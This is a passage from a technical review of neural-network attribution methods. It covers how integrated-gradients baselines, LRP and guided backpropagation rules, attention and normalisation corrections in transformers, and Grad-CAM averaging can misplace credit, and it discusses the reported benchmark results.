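|---|---|---|---|
| Black, $(0,0)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White, $(1,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model needs both pixels, but with each baseline, one pixel gets all the credit and the other gets zero. Exact Shapley values computed with the same baselines assign the same credits, so the zeros are not caused by integrated gradients approximating Shapley values badly.

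The choice of baseline can also affect how people interpret a map. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline to explain a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. They found that the edges of lesions got positive credit and the interiors got negative credit, and concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. If the lesions were dark, the one-pixel example suggests another explanation, because the interiors would also get negative credit if the network responded to darkness.

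### The same factor in other methods

Gradient times input has the same factor, with the baseline fixed at zero. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values for the image with those for a reference image. It then multiplies each pixel's difference from the reference by a number that acts as the average gradient, so a pixel that matches the reference gets no credit. DeepSHAP averages these scores over several reference images, which makes a pixel less likely to match all of them exactly. The plain gradient has no such factor and gives −1 in the one-pixel example, whatever the pixel's brightness. Perturbation methods have a related problem when the mask is the same colour as the part it hides.

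How the software prepares the image also affects which pixels lose credit. Most ImageNet classifiers subtract the average colour of the training images and divide by the standard deviation of each colour channel. Zero is then a medium grey, and black is roughly −2. If the average brightness is 0.45, gradient times input gives the dark pixel in the first example $-(0.05 - 0.45) = +0.40$ instead of −0.05, although the prediction is the same. A pixel with a brightness of 0.45 gets zero.

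With integrated gradients, the analyst can avoid this change by converting black to the normalised scale. If a paper mentions only a "zero baseline", readers can't tell whether dark or medium-grey pixels lose credit. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares baselines for integrated gradients on ResNet-18, using a score that combines adding and deleting pixels (higher is better). The score was 0.156 with a zero image, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. "Zero" presumably meant black here, because a zero image on the normalised scale would have been the average colour, which was tested separately.

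An average baseline has the same effect outside images. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies integrated gradients to the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe a simplified form of convection. With the average state as the baseline, all three variables got little credit whenever the system was near the centre of its range.

### What each baseline hides

Replacing black with another fixed baseline changes which pixels lose credit. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows that a black baseline gives no credit to the black parts of a killer whale, and its interactive figure shows the same effect for any colour the reader picks. A blurred copy of the photograph gives less credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours, because blurring hardly changes them. A random-noise baseline gives less credit to whichever pixels it happens to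 match. Another baseline in the article is the valid image farthest from the original, which is white where the original is dark and black where it is light. No pixel matches this baseline, but it still contains much of the original picture, so it does not represent missing information.

Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, tested these colour, texture and frequency biases on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with added corruptions. They paired each baseline with a related corruption:

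- On photographs with altered brightness or saturation, a black baseline missed dark features such as a boat's hull and the top of a boot.
- On blurred photographs, a blurred baseline failed to pick out meaningful features.
- On noisy photographs, a noise baseline gave very different scores to neighbouring pixels of the same object.

The evidence consists of example heatmaps, which don't measure how much credit the affected pixels lost. The first two results follow directly from the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$. The third is harder to interpret because noise in the photograph can make the gradients themselves irregular.

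Giving dark pixels little credit matters most in medicine, where darkness can be the symptom. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, rejected a black baseline for a skin-cancer classifier because melanomas are often nearly black and would get almost no credit. They used noise baselines instead but did not measure the difference. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, describe a similar problem with pressure recordings of the oesophagus, where low values can mean that a normal muscle contraction is absent, so a baseline of zeros matches the symptom.

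### Averaging over training images

The simplest remedy is to use many baselines. Expected gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, draws a random training image $x'$ and a random point $\alpha$ on the path from it to the input, then averages over many draws:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

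This assumes that an absent pixel could have had any value that occurs at its position in the training images. In the two-pixel example, drawing the black and white baselines equally often gives each pixel a credit of one half.

Averaging does not always remove the neglected colour. In a linear model the gradient is constant, so a pixel's attribution is its weight times its difference from the average training value, and a pixel with exactly that value still gets zero credit. In a non-linear network, the positive and negative differences may not cancel, so such a pixel can get some credit.

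Erion and colleagues found that expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 measures, but mostly by only about 2%. They used synthetic data with correlated features, so the test provides little evidence about colours in photographs.

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on medical images and also tried a more specific baseline, a generated healthy version of the same scan. The table shows how much of each map's credit fell outside the area marked as diseased, so lower is better.

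| Baseline | Oesophageal pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| White | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Blurred copy | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Training images (expected gradients) | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Generated healthy version (diffusion model) | 75% | 85% | 60% |

Expected gradients did slightly better than a black baseline on the pressure recordings but clearly worse on the brain scans. Black may do well on the scans because it gives no credit to the black area around the brain. On the pressure recordings, a white baseline did no better than black. It makes the factor large wherever a contraction is missing, but also in every other dark area.

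The healthy version had the lowest share outside the marked area on all three datasets, but its baseline makes this result more likely because pixels that the generator leaves unchanged get no credit, even if the network relied on them. But the generator's changes alone do not explain the improvement. When Geiger and colleagues used the difference between the two scans as the map, without any gradients, at least 90% of it fell outside the marked area.

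### A baseline learned from the network

Choi and colleagues' own remedy, UNI, computes a separate baseline for each image and network. It first changes the network's weights by one step in the direction that most increases its error on the image, so that the network partly "unlearns" the image. It then searches for a small change to the image that makes the original network's output match the altered network's. The changed image becomes the baseline for integrated gradients. The assumption is that one step of unlearning removes the features the network used.

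The table compares UNI with ordinary integrated gradients. The insertion score measures how quickly the network's confidence rises as pixels appear in order of credit. The correlation is between the total credit of random groups of pixels and the drop in confidence when those pixels are replaced.

| Network | Insertion, integrated gradients | Insertion, UNI | Correlation, integrated gradients | Correlation, UNI |
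|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| VGG-16 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Swin-T | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

UNI scores higher on every network, but its gain on VGG-16 is the smallest for insertion and the largest for correlation. The correlations are also low, and Choi and colleagues report their absolute values, so a map with all its signs reversed would get the same score. Neither measure separates dark pixels from light ones, so the table does not show how much of the colour bias UNI removes.

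The UNI baseline is also very close to the original image. The default settings fix the size of the whole change at 0.25, measured as the square root of the sum of squares. Spread over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image on a scale from 0 to 1, this is typically about a sixth of one of the 256 brightness levels per value. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ therefore now depends on where the search changed the image rather than on whether a pixel is dark. Sundararajan and colleagues had warned about baselines made by tiny, carefully designed changes that fool a network, because the map can show artefacts of the baseline. Choi and colleagues reply that unlearning does erase the important features and makes the network's output change more smoothly around the image.

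### Changing the path

A different path can give credit to a black pixel even with a black baseline. If $\gamma(t)$ is the image at time $t$ on any path from the baseline to the input, the credit becomes

$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(t)}{dt}\,dt.$$

On a straight path, a pixel that starts and ends black never changes, so it gets no credit. On a curved path, the same pixel can brighten and then darken again. In the two-pixel example, suppose the path goes from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$, then to $(1,1)$ and finally to $(1,0)$. The output changes only on the last step, when the second pixel darkens, so that pixel gets all the credit, even though it starts and ends black.

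In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) make the integration path depend on the network. Their method, Geodesic Integrated Gradients, uses a path chosen to avoid regions where the output changes steeply, on the assumption that such regions inflate the credits along a straight path. In their example, ordinary integrated gradients with a black baseline gives black jets little credit even though the classifier recognises them, while the geodesic version highlights them.

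They tested it on 100 photographs with a single network, ConvNeXt. Hiding the pixels it scored highest lowered the network's confidence more than hiding those scored highest by integrated gradients (0.27 against 0.21, and 0.16 for a random map). The new method took about 14 minutes per photograph, compared with one second for integrated gradients. One version of the paper's formula still multiplies the result by $(x_i - x'_i)$, which would keep a black pixel's credit at zero, so the benefit depends on using the general formula above.

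A better path doesn't help in a linear model, because the gradient is the same everywhere and every path gives the same credits. The dark pixel in the first example gets −0.05 on any path. Linear models also contradict a theorem in the paper that credits of opposite sign never cancel on a geodesic path. For $f = x_1 - x_2$, every path from $(0,0)$ to $(2,1)$ gives credits of 2 and −1, which partly cancel.

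### The baseline as a choice of contrast

Defenders of baselines say the low credit is intended. Sundararajan and colleagues liken attribution to assigning blame, where people implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. If black stands for "nothing there", a black pixel has nothing to contribute. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* calls this central to the definition of a baseline, since a map should not highlight missing features as important. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* suggests that an explicit baseline may have an advantage because it "states the question being asked".

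Some researchers choose the baseline deliberately to make use of this effect. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains why a classifier found a tumour in a microscope slide by using patches from tumour-free slides as the baseline. Tissue that looks the same in both should then get little credit, because it does not help explain why the classifier chose "tumour".

The reply is right that the credit is correct for a comparison with the chosen baseline. In the two-pixel example, the map with a black baseline has no bias relative to the Shapley values for that baseline. Relative to Shapley values averaged over the black and white baselines, it gives the dark pixel one half too little. The low credit becomes a bias when someone reads the map as showing everything the network used.

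That misreading is easy because heatmaps are often shown without their baseline. The defence does not cover gradient times input, where the preprocessing sets the contrast and the analyst may not know there is one. It is also weaker when the path passes through unrealistic images. Sarpong and Commey point out that the early part of a path from black lies outside the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients. The credits still add up to the right total, but how they are distributed can depend on the network's response to faint, nearly black photographs.

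## How do relevance propagation and guided backpropagation redistribute credit?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and guided backpropagation need no baseline image, but the simplest LRP rule still gives black pixels no credit. Other rules avoid this, but several of them produce almost the same map for every category.

### The LRP rules

Let $x_i$ be the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight that connects it to unit $j$ in the next layer, so that its contribution to $j$ is $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$. If unit $j$ has the credit $R_j$, the basic rule divides it in proportion to the contributions:

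$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j.$$

When large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the credits become huge. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small number $\varepsilon$ of the same sign to the denominator, but this loses a little credit at each step.

The alpha-beta rule divides credit separately among the positive contributions $z^+$ and the negative contributions $z^-$:

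$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the alpha-beta rule becomes the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions. The gamma rule multiplies every positive weight by $1+\gamma$ and then applies the basic rule, so it approaches z-plus as $\gamma$ grows.

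Take the neuron $\max(0,\,3x_1 - x_2)$ at the point $(1,1)$. Its output is 2, and it has 2 units of credit to pass back.

| Rule | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −1 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 4 | −2 |
| z-plus | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley value, baseline of zero | 2.5 | −0.5 |

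The basic rule shows that $x_2$ lowered the output. The z-plus rule leaves out this effect, so $x_2$ appears to have none. The Shapley values lie between the values given by the two rules.

With more layers, z-plus can also credit an input that does not affect the output. Suppose $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$, $h_2 = \max(0, x_2)$ and the output is $h_1 - h_2$. When both inputs are non-negative, the output is $x_1$. At $(1,1)$, the basic rule gives $x_2$ a credit of 1 through $h_1$ and −1 through $h_2$, which cancel. The z-plus rule assigns all the credit to $h_1$, which splits it evenly between the inputs, so $x_2$ gets half the credit despite having no effect on the output.

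### When basic LRP is gradient times input

In a network built only from linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling, the basic rule returns exactly gradient times input, provided that each denominator includes the unit's bias. To see why, divide each unit's credit by its activation and call the result $g_i = R_i / x_i$. An active ReLU passes its sum on unchanged, so the denominator for unit $j$ equals $x_j$, and the rule becomes

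$$g_i = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\,g_j.$$

This is the formula for passing the gradient back through a layer, so $g_i$ at the input is the gradient. The credit is $x_i g_i$, which means basic LRP also gives little credit to pixels with values close to zero. The epsilon rule with a small $\varepsilon$ gives nearly the same map.

Special rules for the first layer remove this neglect. The $z^B$ rule is for pixels that must lie between a lowest value $l$ and a highest value $h$. It replaces $x_i w_{ij}$ with

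$$x_i w_{ij} - l\,w_{ij}^+ - h\,w_{ij}^-,$$

where $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. For a positive weight this equals $(x_i - l)\,w_{ij}$, which grows as the pixel gets brighter. For a negative weight it equals $(h - x_i)\,|w_{ij}|$, which grows as the pixel gets darker, so a black pixel can get full credit for being black. The $w^2$ rule divides credit in proportion to the squared weights and ignores brightness.

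Practitioners usually combine LRP rules. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) applies the epsilon rule near the output, gamma in the middle layers and $z^B$ near the input. Two maps labelled "LRP" can therefore treat dark pixels in opposite ways.

### Guided backpropagation and image recovery

The ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU only if the unit was active. Guided backpropagation also requires the arriving gradient to be positive. In the example with $h_1 - h_2$, the gradient arriving at $h_2$ is −1, so the method discards it, and the unused input $x_2$ gets the same value as $x_1$.

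Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed what this does to a whole image. They analysed a network with one convolution, a ReLU and a dense layer, all with random weights. Let $y$ be a patch of the image and $w$ a random filter whose weights have standard deviation $c$. The patch activates the filter only if $w \cdot y > 0$, so the active filters all point partly in the direction of $y$. Counting inactive filters as zero, their average is

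$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[w\,\mathbf{1}(w \cdot y > 0)\bigr] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|},$$

a scaled copy of the patch. The plain gradient multiplies each active filter by a weight from the dense layer. These weights are positive as often as negative, so the copies cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive ones, and the copies add up. Joined together, the patches approximately reproduce the photograph, whichever category the map is supposed to explain.

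The approximation works only with enough filters, but fewer are needed when each filter is small. A random network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels produced a recognisable copy of a cat picture. A network of only dense layers with 70,000 hidden units did worse than a convolutional network with 64 filters, even though the image had been shrunk to make the test feasible. The clear pictures that guided backpropagation produces therefore depend partly on convolution.

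Training changes which image patches guided backpropagation keeps. The first layer of a trained network mostly detects edges, so its ReLUs block smooth patches such as sky, and later layers block more, leaving the photograph's edges and textures. Nie and colleagues also found that units in VGG-16's first dense layer had very similar distributions of incoming weights. They infer that each unit sends back nearly the same picture, so changing the category being explained only changes how the method combines these pictures.

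This explanation for trained networks is less rigorous than the theorem for random ones, but several tests support it. When Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda just enough for VGG-16 to classify it as a busby, the gradient map changed greatly but the guided map barely changed. They also loaded trained weights only up to the fifth convolutional block, leaving the later layers random, and the guided map looked almost the same as in the fully trained network. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, swapping one random category for another changed gradient maps much more than guided ones.

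### Why z-plus maps converge

LRP maps can have the same problem. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) found that the maps for different categories were nearly identical on AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced this to the z-plus rule. The rule allows only positive shares, so each layer multiplies the credits by a matrix with no negative entries. They proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The output layer can then change the map's scale but not its pattern.

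Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its credit to the unit directly below and one third to the other. If all the credit starts on the left, after five layers 0.502 of it is on the left and 0.498 on the right. Starting on the right reverses these numbers, so where the credit starts has almost no effect on where it ends up.

Negative shares prevent this. If each unit instead passes 2 times its credit to the unit below and −1 times its credit to the other, the total stays at 1, but the difference triples at each layer. After five layers the credits are 122 and −121. Such a map depends strongly on the starting point and on every small irregularity in the weights. This may be why LRP's developers changed their settings for deeper networks. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ worked well on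 CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, while z-plus was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet.

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network for CIFAR-10, using 200 images. They replaced the credits at a late layer with two random vectors, passed both down and compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Every modified method except basic LRP and DeepLIFT reached a similarity of at least 0.99, although LRP with $\alpha=5$, $\beta=4$ converged less on VGG-16. With z-plus, the median similarity was above 0.999999 even on the six-layer network.

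In convolutional layers they calculated the similarity separately at each position, comparing the mix of credits across feature maps, so the total credit at each position can differ even when the similarity is near 1. Their comparison of whole maps also covers these differences. They produced one map for the correct category and one for a random category, then compared the two with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that is 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1 and the others between 0.4 and 0.8.

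### Which rules escape

Basic LRP avoids this convergence because it is a form of gradient times input. DeepLIFT also avoids it, because positive credit can become negative, and negative credit positive, as it passes back through the layers. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. Integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and perturbation methods don't have this problem because they don't use the modified backpropagation rules.

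Combining rules helps only in some networks. Sixt and colleagues tested the basic rule in the dense layers with the alpha-beta rule in the convolutions. On VGG-16, changing the category could move credit between broad areas of the image but could not change which details stood out within an area. On ResNet-50, global average pooling sent the same credits back to every position, and the convolutions below it converged as before. The theorem does not cover the gamma rule, which keeps some negative shares.

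*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* proposes a correction that subtracts the map for all other categories. This makes the maps look different, but according to Sixt and colleagues it does not remove the convergence, because it only displays the small difference between two nearly equal maps.

### Replies from LRP's developers

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, argue that similar maps for different categories are not surprising, because an image classifier detects all the important features in the same way whatever the category, and only its last linear layer turns them into separate scores. They think it is more reasonable to expect different maps from a network that answers questions about a scene, because the question affects how the hidden layers process the scene. They also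 object that starting from random credits tests a situation that never occurs when explaining a real prediction.

This reply is a reason to expect overlapping maps, but not almost identical ones. Sixt and colleagues found that the z-plus maps for a cat and a dog in the same photograph were practically the same. The last layer gives the shared features different weights for "cat" and "dog", so a map that barely reflects those weights leaves out part of the decision.

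Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that uncorrelated noise gets nearly the best possible score on the parameter-randomisation test when the test uses SSIM, so the test favours noisy methods. They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same after randomisation, because if the lower layers do not respond to a smooth lake, no set of upper layers can make it affect the output. When they tested how well maps predicted the effect of blurring parts of the image, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

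The lower SSIM of gradient maps may partly reflect noise rather than sensitivity to the category, which weakens one part of the case against z-plus. The lake argument explains shared dark areas but not identical credit on a cat and a dog, since the lower layers respond to both. Good results in the blurring test are also compatible with convergence, because in a photograph of a single object, a map of the object's edges can mark the important area without depending on the category.

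*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes reading these maps as pictures of the input information the network used, not as scores. On that reading, the brightness of an edge does not measure how much the edge contributed, so the map cannot show whether one region mattered more than another.

### What skip connections and normalisation require

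A rule has to divide credit between a skip connection and the block it bypasses. If the skip path carries 4 and the block contributes −3, the sum is 1. The basic rule gives the paths 4 and −3, while z-plus gives everything to the skip path. Skip connections also slow convergence. In the two-unit example, sending half the credit straight down the skip connection at each layer would leave a split of 0.57 to 0.43 after five layers. ResNet-50 still has enough layers to converge.

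Skip connections also affect what a correct map should look like after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34 and found that the category scores stayed correlated with the original ones, because the skip path carries information around the randomised layer.

After training, batch normalisation multiplies each feature map by a fixed constant and adds another, so software can merge it into the preceding convolution before applying LRP. Merging matters with the z-plus rule because, if the multiplier is negative and the two steps stay separate, the rule credits the inputs that raised the convolution's output and so lowered the normalised value.

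Layer normalisation, common in transformers, subtracts the mean of a token's values and divides by their standard deviation, which changes with every input. With only two values, 3 and 1, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the outputs are 1 and −1. Any other pair with the larger value first gives the same outputs, so the gradient is zero and gradient times input gives neither value any credit. With longer tokens the individual credits need not be zero, but they still add up to practically zero. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) named layer normalisation and attention as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. The usual remedy treats the standard deviation as a constant. The credits for the first output are then 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the output of 1.

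In attention, the weights $a$ and the token values $v$ that they multiply both depend on the input. If $a = 2$ and $v = 3$, the product is 6, but gradient times input assigns 6 to each factor, for a total of 12. A propagation rule can avoid this double counting by holding the attention weights constant, as DAVE does, or by splitting the credit equally between weights and values, which lets some of it reach the tokens that determined the weights.

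### Measured effects in transformers

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, split the credit equally and added a rule for the softmax, which turns raw attention scores into weights. They measured how much faster a prediction deteriorates when the most important parts are removed first than when the least important are, so a higher score is better. On the vision transformer ViT-B-16, gradient times input scored 0.80, LRP with constant attention weights 2.53 and AttnLRP 6.19. Adding the gamma rule to the linear layers of the constant-weight version raised its score to 6.06, so most of the gain came from that rule. The attention rule mattered more for text. On film reviews with the language model LLaMa 2, which needed no gamma rule, AttnLRP scored 2.50 and LRP with constant attention weights 1.72.

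*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) applies similar corrections to gradient methods. It holds attention weights and the divisors in layer normalisation constant during the backward pass, and halves the gradient where two processed copies of the input multiply each other. The predictions stay the same. The table shows the average precision, in per cent, with which each map ranked the object's pixels above the background. FullGrad+ adds up gradient-times-input maps from every layer, including credit for the biases.

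| Method | ViT-L | EVA2-S | FlexiViT-L | DeiT3-H | Average of seven networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 42.0 | 37.7 | 39.8 | 37.8 | 38.3 |
| Gradient times input | 43.6 | 42.5 | 41.4 | 39.6 | 39.9 |
| Gradient times input with LibraGrad | 53.6 | 72.1 | 60.4 | 49.0 | 54.8 |
| AttnLRP | 47.2 | 73.1 | 43.4 | 36.0 | 50.4 |
| FullGrad+ | 44.2 | 51.5 | 44.1 | 40.6 | 43.4 |
| FullGrad+ with LibraGrad | 64.5 | 79.4 | 75.1 | 65.1 | 67.9 |

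Without the corrections, gradient times input does barely better than chance at placing credit on the object. On EVA2-S, removing the layer normalisation correction lowered the precision of FullGrad+ from 79.4 to 72.1, and removing the attention correction had almost the same effect. AttnLRP ranges from excellent on EVA2-S to slightly below chance on DeiT3-H. Achtibat and colleagues warn that its results on vision transformers depend on the choice of $\gamma$, which may explain some of this range. For all these methods, placing more credit on the object is an improvement only if the network relied on the object.

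LRP implementations also differ in which parts of the network they cover. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early LRP code for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the dense layers between them. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid such gaps by applying LRP to the basic operations that the software records during a prediction, so that a new architecture does not need its own rules.

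None of these rules gives credit to a token's position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that some transformers add a position vector $P$ to each patch's content vector $E$ and use both, so a map that counts only $E$ loses part of the total credit. Their method divides the credit between the two with the epsilon rule and has separate rules for rotary encodings. In their example images, AttnLRP concentrated credit on a few patches, while the credit for position spread over the whole animal, a snake or a shark.

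On three sizes of the vision transformer DeiT, including credit for position raised the overlap between the map and the object's outline by 1.3 to 3.1 percentage points. Removing the least important patches first also did less damage to the predictions. Removing the most important patches first gave mixed results, with AttnLRP ahead in half of the comparisons. The final map adds the credit for content and position together, so a reader needs the two separate maps to tell which of them gave a central patch its high score.

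## Why can Grad-CAM highlight regions the network does not use?

Grad-CAM avoids the convergence of z-plus maps, but it averages the gradient over all positions, which can give credit to places the network ignores.

It multiplies each feature map $A^k$ of a late layer, with $h$ rows and $w$ columns, by its average gradient $\alpha_k$ and adds up the results:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad G_{ij} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr).$$

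The weight $\alpha_k$ is the same at every position. If the later layers use a feature map only in the top half of the image, Grad-CAM still applies the weight to the bottom half.

One example is a network with a single 2 by 2 feature map, whose output is the sum of the two activations in the top row. The bottom row has outgoing weights of zero.

| Position | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
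|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Top right | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The average gradient is one half, so Grad-CAM scores every position at half its activation. The bottom left position gets the highest score although it cannot affect the output.

The last column shows HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin (2020) proposed in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position and adds up the products over the feature maps. This is gradient times input, applied to a late layer instead of the image. If one linear layer follows, the scores are the Shapley values of the positions, with all-zero activations as the baseline. If several dense layers follow, this is not guaranteed.

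Averaging can also hide a region that the network uses. If the bottom row had weights of −1 instead of 0, the average gradient would be zero and Grad-CAM's map would be blank, although every position affects the output.

People may still prefer the less accurate map. Draelos and Carin asked online workers to compare 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps without telling them which was which. For most of the 20 categories, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's map to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object. The network in this test ended in one linear layer, so HiResCAM showed exactly which positions had raised the score. In example chest CT scans, Grad-CAM made it look as if a network had used the heart and the body wall to detect lung disease, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

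### Untrained networks

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that Grad-CAM gives positive scores, on average, to regions that an untrained network cannot use. Their network has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the bottom half of the pooled maps to zero, and drew the other weights and the filters from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected score at any position satisfies

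$$\mathbb{E}[G_{ij}] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\|m\|.$$

Here $h'$ and $w'$ are the height and width of the maps after pooling, and $\|m\|$ is the norm of the image patch in the position's receptive field. The bound is above zero unless the patch is completely black. It does not depend on whether the position is in the half that the network uses, so equally bright patches in the two halves have the same expected score.

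With random weights, each $\alpha_k$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the weighted sum averages zero. Grad-CAM's final step replaces negative sums with zero, which makes the average positive. The theorem describes an average over many random networks, so a given position in a single network may well score zero.

### A trained network with a dead zone

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested a trained variant of VGG16 that cannot use the lowest 54 pixel rows, or 24% of the image. The correct category was among its top five predictions for 87.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 90.4% without the restriction.

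STACK-MIX and STACK-GEN are sets of 100 images each, and every image shows two animals of the same category. Each STACK-MIX image joins the top 170 rows of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. STACK-GEN contains generated pictures of one animal on top of another, cropped so that one of the animals lies mostly in the dead zone.

The measure is the norm of the scores in the dead zone divided by the norm of the whole map. For a uniform map, this ratio would be $\sqrt{54/224}$, or 49%. The last column of the table gives the STACK-MIX result as the root mean square score in the dead zone, expressed as a percentage of the root mean square score elsewhere.

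| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN | Dead zone relative to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% | 36% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% | 38% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% | 41% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% | 43% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% | 53% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% | 61% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% | 107% |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM do not use gradients. Score-CAM weights each feature map by the network's score for the parts of the image that the map highlights, and Ablation-CAM weights it by the drop in the score when the map is removed. Their results are close to Grad-CAM's, so the problem comes from giving each feature map a single weight, however a method calculates it. EigenCAM uses the strongest pattern in the feature maps and does not use the later layers, so it cannot detect that those layers are unable to use the dead zone.

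These images make the problem easy to see, because an animal in the dead zone activates many of the same filters as the visible animal. Grad-CAM would probably highlight an empty lawn there less strongly. The results also vary a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points for Grad-CAM on STACK-MIX.

HiResCAM scores zero because the gradient is zero in the bottom nine rows of the last feature maps. But its enlarged map is blank over the lowest 136 pixel rows, 61% of the image, even though the network can use the upper 82 of those rows.

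Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau note in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* (2025) that Grad-CAM assigns importance to the dead zone even though it passes the parameter-randomisation test.

### Why ResNet avoids the averaging problem

With global average pooling, every position in a feature map contributes equally to the mean, so the gradient is the same at all positions. Averaging the gradient therefore changes nothing, and Grad-CAM on the last feature maps gives the same result as HiResCAM, up to a constant factor. Draelos and Carin prove this for networks with one linear layer after the pooling, such as ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet. To compare the two methods, they had to remove the pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121.

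VGG and AlexNet end in dense layers instead, so the two methods can differ on those networks. The methods can also differ on a ResNet if the analyst applies them to an earlier layer, because later convolutions may treat positions differently.

### From the feature map back to the image

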